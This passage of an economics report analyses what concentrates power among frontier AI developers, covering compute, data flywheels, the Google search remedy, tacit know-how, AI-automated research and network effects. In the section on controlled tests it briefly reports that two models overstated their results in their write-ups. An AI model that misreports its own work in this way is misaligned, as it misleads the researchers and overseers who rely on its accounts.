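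Shortages give large developers one way to reinforce their lead. A developer with fast-growing revenue can outbid others for scarce chips and then serve more customers. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, their combined share would double in two and a half years. But large contracts for capacity may become a burden if the developer later falls behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

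### How xAI bought its way in

Korinek and Vipra's best evidence that a company with enough money could still enter the market was xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It caught up with rivals that had years of sunk investment. Its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three on the leaderboard within 17 months, and in February 2025 Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

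xAI did not stay near the top in scale, and by the end of 2025 it was probably fifth in compute. After becoming part of SpaceX, it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Google has also rented capacity from SpaceX. xAI's chips had kept their value better than its market position had, because rivals were willing to pay to use them. Entry is therefore less risky than it looks from the headline costs, at least while compute is scarce, because an entrant whose models disappoint can rent out its data centres.

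xAI is only one case, and an unusual one, with a very rich founder and close ties to the social network X. The price of entry has also risen. In 2024 a challenger faced an OpenAI that spent about $5 billion on research compute, and few companies could fund anything like its 2026 budget. The circle of possible entrants now consists mainly of large technology companies, states and firms that either will finance.

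### Where scale gives lasting control

Control based on scale lasts longest in the stages of production where assets age slowly and new entrants need more than money. By that standard, it is least durable in AI models and probably most durable in chip manufacturing.

Korinek and Vipra describe several companies in the chip supply chain as close to monopolists at their own stage of production. The best known are TSMC of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML of the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments have tried to build their own chip industries with public money. The United States allocated more than $50 billion to domestic chip research and manufacturing in 2022, and the European Union allocated €43 billion in 2023. China's latest state fund was worth $47.5 billion. These programmes total less than the four largest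 cloud investors spent in a single quarter of 2026. Larger sums might do more, but fabrication also requires specialised equipment and experience that subsidies cannot quickly supply.

Chip design looked almost as secure in 2024, when Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that Nvidia held 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres. That figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. At the end of 2025, Google had computing power equivalent to roughly five million H100s, almost four million of which came from its own chips. Epoch AI attributes about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. These companies are all big enough to consider paying the fixed cost of designing their own chips, so the greatest threat to Nvidia's scale comes from its largest customers. Nvidia's suppliers have also gained ground,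 as memory has risen from 52% of the component cost of an AI chip in early 2024 to 63%.

Cloud companies own the buildings and power connections, which outlast several generations of chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 58% of the capacity of the world's largest data centres, according to industry figures that Channel Dive reported, so AI developers cannot easily avoid all three. Any one of them has less power over a big developer that can split its work among several, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, than over a small developer with one supplier.

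### States that control the supply

The short life of chips benefits a state that can cut off the supply more than it benefits the chips' owners. Chips already delivered keep working after an export ban, but the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If that growth continued, a country with 5% of the total that received no new chips would have under 2% after one year and about 0.6% after two. Owners have to keep buying new chips, so the supplier regains leverage with each generation. Rented compute gives even quicker leverage, since a government can order a cloud company to shut off a foreign customer's access immediately.

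Export controls do not fully block China's access to computing power. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China in 2024, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. Neither source seems large enough to close a gap of millions of chips.

Concentrated supply also makes domestic rules easier to enforce, because a government can supervise frontier training by starting with a few chip suppliers and cloud companies. But a rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute will cover more models over time. Only Grok-3 had passed 10²⁶ operations in February 2025, but on the trend Epoch AI extrapolated, about 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The regulator would then have to raise the threshold or supervise many more developers.

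A country that uses its power to cut off another's supply can weaken that power. After the United States tightened its controls and official Nvidia exports to China paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export a more advanced chip there. Chinese firms that have paid to adapt their software and data centres to Huawei's chips have less reason to switch back, and the Chinese government has a domestic industry to protect. Lifting an export control may therefore not restore the dependence on foreign chips that made the control effective.

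## Learning from users: the data flywheel

Years of experience with customers are harder for a newcomer to buy than chips and data centres. A developer with many users can see which answers they accept, which they correct and what they ask next. If that information improves the product and the better product attracts more users, the developer has a data flywheel. An early lead in customers could then become a lead in quality. This is a version of Arthur's learning effect in which the seller does most of the learning.

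### Every link has to hold

Suppose that 1% more use produces a% more useful data, that 1% more data makes the product b% better, and that a 1% better product attracts c% more use. Each turn of the loop then turns 1% more use into a further a × b × c%. If a is 1, b is 0.1 and c is 3, that is 0.3%. A developer that gains 10% more users by luck later gains another 3%, then 0.9%, and so on, and ends up about 14% ahead. If a × b × c is above 1, each gain is bigger than the one before, and the lead grows without limit. If any of the three is zero, extra use brings in no further use.

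The strength of a data flywheel depends on how much the next user's data improves the product, and these returns usually fall as data accumulates. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the lagging firm if returns fall quickly enough. Suppose a spelling corrector's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples it has learned from. If a rival with one million examples gets 10% wrong, a leader with nine million gets 3.3% wrong. If both firms double their data, the rival's error rate falls to 7.1% and the leader's to 2.4%. The gap shrinks from 6.7 percentage points to 4.7, even though the leader collected nine times as many new examples.

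The advantage a firm gains from user data also depends on whether its product learns across users or about each user separately. A search engine that learns from a million people which page answers a question improves for everyone, including people who have never used it, while an assistant that remembers one person's projects improves only for that person. Stored memory is a switching cost that gives existing customers a reason to stay, but it does little to attract new ones. A small rival can learn just as much about each of its own customers, so only learning across users gives the larger firm an advantage from its size.

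The last link in the flywheel, where a better product attracts more users, usually works differently for a public authority. A tax office that audits more returns may get better at choosing which ones to audit, but taxpayers don't choose the office for its quality. The loop closes only if legislators respond to the better results with a wider mandate or a bigger budget.

### A model in which one firm takes over

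Zhang and Zhang (2026) model the data flywheel mathematically in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. Each developer has a stock of useful data, D. Serving customers adds ηQ to it each year, where Q is the amount of use and η is the rate at which the developer turns use into training material. The stock loses a fraction μ of its value each year because what people ask about changes. Zhang and Zhang call the ratio η/μ the flywheel intensity. They argue that above some critical intensity, a market of equal firms becomes unstable and a small lead grows until one firm has the whole market.

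In one simulation of four developers, one started with 10% more data than the others, and intensity ranged from 0.5 to 2.5. Below an intensity of about 1.5, the advantage faded and the market stayed evenly divided, but above that the leader became a monopolist.

Zhang and Zhang didn't measure the actual intensity in the AI industry, so 1.5 shouldn't be treated as a fact about that industry. They set the intensity at 1.2 in their baseline because that is below the threshold. Their robustness test varies the baseline by up to 20% in either direction, so the intensity never exceeds 1.44, which is still short of the region where one firm takes over.

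There is also a problem with the algebra. Their condition for instability is

(ηQ / μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

Here θ measures how strongly customers respond to a better model, N is the number of firms, γ(1 − α) is the contribution of data to quality, and δ₂ is the force meant to pull the firms back together. With the baseline values, the second term is 1.875, the third is 0.845 and δ₂ is 0.6. When the data stock is steady, additions equal losses, so ηQ equals μD and the first term is 1 at every intensity. The left side is therefore about 1.6, well above 0.6. Taken literally, the condition implies that the market tips at every intensity, including those at which it was stable in the simulation.

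The intensity cancels out because if every developer gets better at extracting data, they all gain in proportion, so a leader with twice the use still has twice the data. Higher intensity may even weaken the loop, since compute and data are complements in this model and extra data helps a firm less when it already has plenty relative to its compute.

The result also depends heavily on δ₂, which has two conflicting roles. In the instability condition it helps laggards recover. Elsewhere in the model it makes a laggard's technology lose value faster than the leader's, which widens the gap between them. In another simulation, a developer that permanently raised its research effort by half took nearly the whole market within five years, with no change in flywheel intensity. So the model can produce a monopoly for reasons that have little to do with user data.

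Decay still affects how long an advantage lasts. If two developers have equal use from now on, the gap between their data stocks shrinks at the rate μ. If data loses half its value each year, an eighth of the gap remains after three years. An incumbent can therefore keep benefiting from its old data for a while after its users leave, but not for long if the data ages quickly.

### What the evidence from web search shows

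Courts have examined the flywheel most closely in web search. In 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. When deciding on remedies in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) described how the flywheel works. Google uses data about its users at every stage of search, from deciding which pages to collect to ranking the results. Better results attract more users, and more users bring in more data and advertising revenue.

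Google receives nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile. One analysis found that, of the 3.7 million different phrases people typed into Google or Bing over seven days, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Google's advantage is greatest for rare, local and very recent queries. Witnesses described an "80-20 problem": a new firm with enough capital can build an index that answers 80% of queries fairly soon, but the rest require obscure pages that are hard to find.

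These figures are better evidence for the first link than for the second. Most distinct phrases are probably rare, so a firm with many times the traffic would be the only one to see most of them, even if they added nothing to quality. On the second link, Mehta accepted that more data would improve smaller search engines at an increasing rate until diminishing returns set in. This suggests that a small search engine can be stuck below a useful scale, while Google may gain little from its next billion queries.

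The link from quality to use is harder to isolate, because Google also paid for use. It paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and about half of all American queries came through the default placements covered by its contracts. Google's share rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, but data, payments, good engineering and Microsoft's slow response to smartphones all contributed. Mehta declined to separate their effects. He found that the contracts had contributed significantly to the monopoly, but that Google's lawful advantages had also been important. Partly for that reason, he refused to make Google sell Chrome.

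### Does use improve frontier models?

Unlike a search engine, an AI model gets most of its initial knowledge from people who never used it. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public internet. The developer then adjusts it for particular uses, for instance by having people rate its answers. A newcomer can therefore build a capable model before it has any customers.

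However, public text is becoming harder to get. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, as did about half of news sites in a sample of ten advanced countries. This scarcity favours companies with large private collections, such as Google, Meta and xAI, which all train on material from their own platforms. But their advantage comes mostly from owning YouTube, Facebook or X, and it becomes a flywheel only if better AI models also bring in more of that material.

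Google had unusually good reasons to use its search data, the largest collection of search behaviour in the world. According to Mehta, it considered pre-training its Gemini models on what people searched for and clicked, but decided that the benefits weren't worth the cost. He also found little evidence that Google used such data in later stages of training Gemini for Search or its chatbot. Google faced an order to share its data, which gave it an incentive to play down the data's value, and clicks on web links may be less useful for training a chatbot than corrections to its answers. Even so, search data doesn't seem to have been a main input to Gemini, a leading AI model.

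Market shares support the same conclusion. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of the American market in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini and 3% for Anthropic's Claude. Yet Korinek and Vipra calculated from a leaderboard they consulted a month earlier that OpenAI's top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating Claude in a given comparison. If use were the main source of quality, a developer with nearly 30 times Claude's share should have been much further ahead. The comparison is crude, because the shares may leave out people who reached Claude through other companies' software. OpenAI may also have needed more time to turn its users' data into better models. Still, such a narrow lead is hard to reconcile with a strong flywheel at that time, and Korinek and Vipra also judged that user data was not the main source of improvement.

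Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, might produce a stronger feedback loop because their users reveal whether the code worked and which parts needed fixing. This is clearer feedback than a thumbs-up on an essay. But a developer can get much of the same feedback without users by building or buying simulated environments that give the agent programming tasks and automatically check the results. The flywheel gives a lasting advantage only where customers reveal something a developer can't produce or buy, such as how a hospital's staff work around a badly designed form.

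Synthetic data, which AI models generate, further weakens the link between users and quality, although Zhang and Zhang expect it to strengthen the flywheel. A developer can make this data with computing power instead of customers. Where this works, the advantage moves to whoever has the most computing power. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 estimate that synthetic data would make up about 70% of the training data for GPT-5, then a future OpenAI model.

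Feedback also becomes less useful as models improve. A million corrections of arithmetic mistakes do little to help train a model that no longer makes them, although evidence about what users want may stay useful for longer. Some use yields no training data because customers can refuse permission. Businesses also often hold the most relevant data. If a health-care provider adapts a model to its own treatment records, it can keep what it learns and perhaps take the records to another supplier.

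### A court tries to weaken the flywheel

A regulator can weaken a flywheel by giving rivals data from users they don't have. In the adoption model discussed earlier, letting half of each user's contribution reach the other side doubled the lead needed for lock-in. Mehta attempted something similar in his remedy, which requires Google to give "qualified competitors" some of its data on users' searches and clicks, along with information about the web pages in its index. Companies that make generative AI products can benefit too, because Mehta saw them as potential challengers to Google.

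Mehta made the order much narrower than the government had asked for. Competitors get a list of web addresses with details such as when Google last visited each page and how likely the page is to be spam, but they still have to collect and process the pages themselves. Google doesn't have to share its advertising data or its Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things. It provides the index information only once, as a snapshot that Mehta intended to help competitors get started. The Knight-Georgetown Institute worries that such limits could make both the index sharing and the user-data sharing ineffective.

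The value of Google's user data to rivals depends heavily on how often Google has to supply it. One of Google's ranking models uses a sample of just 70 days of search logs, so regular supplies of recent data may be worth more than a huge archive. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2026) leaves it to an expert committee to recommend the frequency. A one-off transfer would help a rival get started, but Google would soon regain most of its advantage as the data aged.

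Data sharing also has drawbacks. Google's economist Kevin Murphy argued that a company will invest less if it has to share what its investments produce. The government's expert replied that stronger rivals would force Google to keep innovating, and Mehta mostly agreed. Privacy is harder to deal with. Google argues that the order would put the private searches of hundreds of millions of Americans at risk, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. Korinek and Vipra point out that laws that protect users by restricting transfers of data between firms, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, may also increase the market power of the firms that already hold the most data.

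The remedy has also been slow to take effect. In May 2026, eight months after the ruling, Mehta refused to suspend the sharing requirement during Google's appeal. According to MLex (2026), he refused because sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it would do. He left Google free to renew its request later, and the government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access.

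Even if Google shared its data promptly and generously, it could keep paying to be the default search engine. Mehta declined to ban these payments, partly because phone makers and browser companies depend on the money and partly because investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might compete with search. The states that sued Google want the appeals court to impose a ban. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported their argument that Google can otherwise use its past gains to buy future defaults. They have a point, because a rival with better data still needs people to try its product. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the Justice Department and Google had jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

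The order is meant to last six years, and it may have little political support at first. Google has had a strong reason to contest it from the start, while the companies most likely to defend it are those that have built products on the shared data. Each month of delay postpones the point at which such companies exist and would be harmed by losing that data.

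## Know-how, skilled people and AI that does AI research

A court can order a company to hand over its search logs, but not everything its engineers have learned from years of mistakes. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* makes a similar distinction for nuclear weapons programmes. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and therefore stored and copied. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps could not be, so it spreads mostly when the people who have it move.

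### The learning curve

A learning curve shows how a producer's unit cost falls with experience, which is usually measured by total past output. In the standard form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time experience doubles. If that percentage is 20%, a firm with eight times its rival's experience is three doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the rival's. If the rival then hires enough experienced people to have half the leader's experience, the leader is only one doubling ahead and its unit cost is 80% of the rival's.

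The rival can also close most of the gap by gaining experience as fast as the leader. Suppose the leader has eight units of experience and the rival has one. If each adds eight more, they have 16 and nine, and the leader's cost is 83% of the rival's. To preserve its original advantage, the leader would have to keep gaining experience eight times as fast as the rival.

### How know-how disappears

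The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, according to an article in The Independent, and many of them worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

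*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) concludes that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, nuclear weapons would to some extent be uninvented. Documents would survive, but building the weapons again would partly resemble inventing them afresh.

Lost know-how can help to preserve a political settlement. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse. When experts retire without successors, a ban on their technology becomes harder to undo, but a company that leads in that technology loses some of its advantage.

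### What frontier developers know

Some of what AI developers know is tacit in the same way. An experienced engineer may sense from the shape of an error curve that a training run is failing because of a faulty chip rather than bad data, but be unable to state a rule for telling the two apart. Developers also have to work out which sources of text to mix, in what proportions, and what to filter out.

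Much of this knowledge comes from experiments that never lead to a product, because the people who see a run fail know not to try it again. OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute for final training runs, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

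A lot of valuable know-how is secret without being tacit. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data on how fast its research was progressing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that was the real reason, the company believed a few pages could save its rivals time. Rivals can get such pages through theft or a leak much faster than they can acquire an engineer's intuition.

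### People who change employers

Inventing a method has not guaranteed a lasting lead in using it. Researchers at Google Brain invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But Korinek and Vipra recount that OpenAI led the field from 2018 and that the rapid rise of language models surprised Google. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its model had briefly topped the leaderboard by March 2024. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later founded xAI.

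In 2025 Meta hired researchers away from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new superintelligence lab, reportedly offering some more than $100 million. Offers that large suggest published papers were a poor substitute for these people, although Meta may have been paying for their ability as much as for what they knew about rivals' methods.

Keeping staff would not fully solve the problem, because developers are growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, at least half of the staff at any time have been there less than a year, so either newcomers pick up the know-how quickly or a small core of people holds most of it. In either case, a rival may need only a few good hires to acquire it.

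Staff who move between neighbouring firms can give a whole region's firms an advantage over firms elsewhere, though not over one another. Suppose eight firms in one region and a ninth abroad have equal experience, and the eight exchange so many staff that each can use what all eight have learned. Each of the eight then has, in effect, eight times the foreign firm's experience, and on the same learning curve its cost is 51% of the foreign firm's.

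Distance and borders keep much of this exchange local. An engineer in San Francisco can change employers without moving, and California's courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. Joining a company in another country may require a visa and a new language. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic took their know-how to another company in the United States. Still, Korinek and Vipra found several Chinese developers ranked close behind the American leaders in 2024, so a country can't rely on its residents staying put to keep its lead.

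The same job market affects the bodies that oversee AI developers. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). During that time, a colleague had to check one METR team member's work because that person had been discussing a job at Anthropic. The person declined the offer, but a rule that depends on expert inspectors will be hard to enforce if the companies can keep hiring the inspectors.

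### When AI improves AI

If a model can design an experiment, run it and interpret the result, some of the know-how that used to be in employees' heads becomes part of the product. The model's abilities then help in developing the next one, which is a learning effect where some of the gains from experience are stored in the technology itself.

Cunningham and colleagues model the process with two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles when developers need only half as much training compute to reach the same level of ability. Capability, C, is how much the resulting models can do. A affects its own growth through two loops:

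- Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. In most industries they make further growth harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first.
- A higher A produces more capable models, which then help researchers to find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core loop.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates without any additional researchers or chips if

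(direct effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on new improvements) > 1

Suppose a 1% rise in A directly increases the improvements found each year by 0.4%. It also makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.25% to the year's improvements. The 1% rise in A therefore increases yearly improvements by 0.4% + 2 × 0.25%, or 0.9%. Because improvements grow more slowly than A, A's growth rate falls unless the developer keeps adding people or computing power. If each 1% of capability added 0.35% instead, the total would be 1.1%, and A's growth rate would rise even without those additions.

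Even AI that could do all the research would not guarantee acceleration, since ideas might get harder to find faster than the models improve. Acceleration can also be temporary if AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and even infinite efficiency would cut it only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts, and they expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked.

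To compare their condition with real data, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff had estimated that a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Even if those 16 points accounted for that entire gain, it would amount to only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

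Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is very rough. It relies partly on estimates from 2024, and an average over 16 points could hide a much stronger effect from the latest few. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

A developer can benefit from the loop even if it never passes the threshold. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its models become good enough to double its pace. The follower builds equally good models six months later and doubles its own pace. By then, the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old rate, so its lead in capability has doubled, though the follower still reaches each level six months later. That delay would grow only if the leader had another advantage, such as more compute for experiments. It could buy the chips for this with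 revenue from its better models.

### How fast is the loop running?

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI does, and describes its approach in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how people and models did them, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous.

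That is a very fast rise, but the share of work Claude does isn't the same as how much it speeds up research. If that 26% used to take 26% of the time, Claude now did it instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, or smaller if people spent a lot of time checking its results. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings.

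Other internal figures suggest that models are absorbing some engineering know-how. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code* that the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implies researchers got more than twice as much done, provided the code is as good as before, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

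METR's own assessment is better evidence because it is based on results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

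The public evidence for the doubling is weaker than the headline suggests. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmark scores, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said its conclusions also drew on the redacted evidence, which outsiders can't check.

If the pace of AI progress really has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers' labour is only one input into better algorithms, alongside compute for experiments, so labour would have to speed up four to nine times. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about ten times. Anthropic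 staff have informally reported a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models, but people are bad at judging their own productivity, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely.

Tadepalli (2026) challenges METR's 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, as distinct from the training compute that METR ruled out. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling both inputs makes progress four times as fast, while quadrupling labour alone makes it only 2.1 times as fast. Accounting for the added compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If that is right, the research loop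 depends heavily on scale, and a rival with equally good models but less money could not match the leader's pace.

Technical changes can also speed up AI progress without any automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. These models can't fully explain METR's result, because its baseline period already includes Anthropic's first reasoning models.

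Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements could both be true if the speed-up came after the report, or if AI's help only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. As an executive, Kavukcuoglu also has commercial reasons to talk up the company's models.

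In controlled tests, models still have difficulty inventing training methods and choosing experiments. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. In another test, agents worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. They proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, who faulted the agents' choice of experiments and rejected both results.

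AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic considerably, mostly by doing work that people assign and then check. Choosing which experiments are worth running and knowing when a result is wrong still depend much more on people, so a rival can gain a lot by hiring the right researchers.

### Easier to copy or easier to hoard?

Automation makes know-how easier to copy because it turns experience into files. When a model learns to speed up training code, anyone with access to that model can use the skill, including a rival developer that buys access. Rivals then gain less from poaching the engineers who used to do this work.

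But developers don't sell their best models immediately. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models internally than the public ones and run them with vastly more compute. Automation also reduces the number of people who need to know a method. If 1,000 employees know it and a tenth leave each year, 100 people a year take it elsewhere. If models do most of the work and only 50 employees understand it, that number falls to five.

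Leaks of know-how will therefore probably become rarer but larger. An engineer who leaves takes one person's experience and needs time to rebuild the methods at a new employer. Someone who steals a model's parameters, the research code and the records of failed runs could give a rival most of the leader's experience at once. In the learning-curve example, that would eliminate a three-doubling lead. Relying on automated research makes a developer less vulnerable to poaching but more vulnerable to espionage.

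Hoarding would also weaken the regional advantage. If fewer people carry know-how between neighbouring firms, the eight firms in the earlier example would learn less from one another, and the firm with the best internal models would keep more of the advantage. The government would lose the benefit of several strong domestic developers, but it could more easily find out what the leading one knows, because it can demand written records. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for information such as the unredacted METR report.

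Automated research could also make a ban on frontier AI development easier to reverse. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on experts retiring without successors, but a stored model retains the ability to debug a training run. A government that wanted know-how to fade would have to find and delete the models as well as disperse the teams. If it succeeded after years of automation, the loss of know-how could be severe, because few people would have done the work themselves.

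## Coordination effects and self-fulfilling expectations

Scale, user data and know-how help a developer by making its product better or cheaper to supply. The two remaining sources on Arthur's list, coordination effects and adaptive expectations, depend on what other people choose.

Coordination effects depend on what others use now, and adaptive expectations depend on what people think others will use. A student might learn a programming language that few employers use because she expects many to adopt it by the time she graduates. The two mechanisms usually occur together, but expectations can break down faster, because people can change their minds about a product's future in an afternoon but take longer to stop using it.

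### How expectations can pick a winner

Economists call coordination effects in product markets network effects. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. A telephone becomes more useful as more people get one, which is a direct effect. The effect is indirect for personal computers, where buyers care how many others own the same kind because companies write more software for a kind with more owners. Similarly, foreign carmakers' sales started slowly because buyers knew that these brands had fewer and less experienced mechanics.

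The model in the article contains both mechanisms. A customer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is its value to that customer without other users and v(y) is the extra value of a network that the customer expects to have y users. Each additional user adds less than the one before. If two firms have no production costs, firm i can charge

p_i = A + v(y_i) − z

where A is the highest r of any customer and z is the two firms' total sales. Customers form their expectations first, and then each firm chooses how much to sell. An outcome counts as an equilibrium only if the expectations come true.

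Suppose A is 10 and v(y) is 40y/(15 + y). These numbers are not from the article. If the products are compatible, users of both form a single network.

| Products | What customers expect | Sales of firms 1 and 2 | Profits of firms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible | Firm 1 will have every customer | 15 and 0 | 225 and 0 |
| Incompatible | An even split | 8 and 8 | 63 and 63 |
| Compatible | An even split | 11.4 and 11.4 | 129 and 129 |

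The firms are identical, yet if everyone expects firm 1 to take the market, it does. Firm 2 would have to pay customers more than 5 each to take its product. The table also shows why a dominant firm may refuse to make its product compatible with its rival's. Its profit would fall from 225 to 129, while its rival's would rise from zero to 129. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society.

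In this model, expectations can give one firm the whole market only if network effects are large. The firm's network has to add at least as much value as A, the most that anyone would pay for the product on its own. AI models are very useful even to people who don't know any other users, so this condition looks hard to meet.

### Apps, protocols and consultants

Most network effects in AI are indirect. An app maker has more reason to write a plugin for an agent with many users, and more plugins make the agent more attractive. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, could connect to more than 4,000 apps through the company's plugins when they launched in September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Consultants who install models can have a similar effect, much as repair services do for other products. Anthropic has put $100 million into a network of partner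 firms and started a certification programme (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). The partners include large consultancies such as Accenture, and a business may prefer the model that its consultants already know how to install.

These effects favour one developer only if the app makers and consultants stick to that developer. But Accenture can train people on several models, and an app maker that has written one plugin can write a second fairly easily, especially with a coding agent.

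Shared protocols reduce the cost further. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A tool built to such a standard can work with rival models, which is roughly the compatible case in the table. Coordination then makes the protocol hard to replace, while the developers that use it stay interchangeable. Each Dot also has its own browser, so it can use websites whose owners never wrote a plugin.

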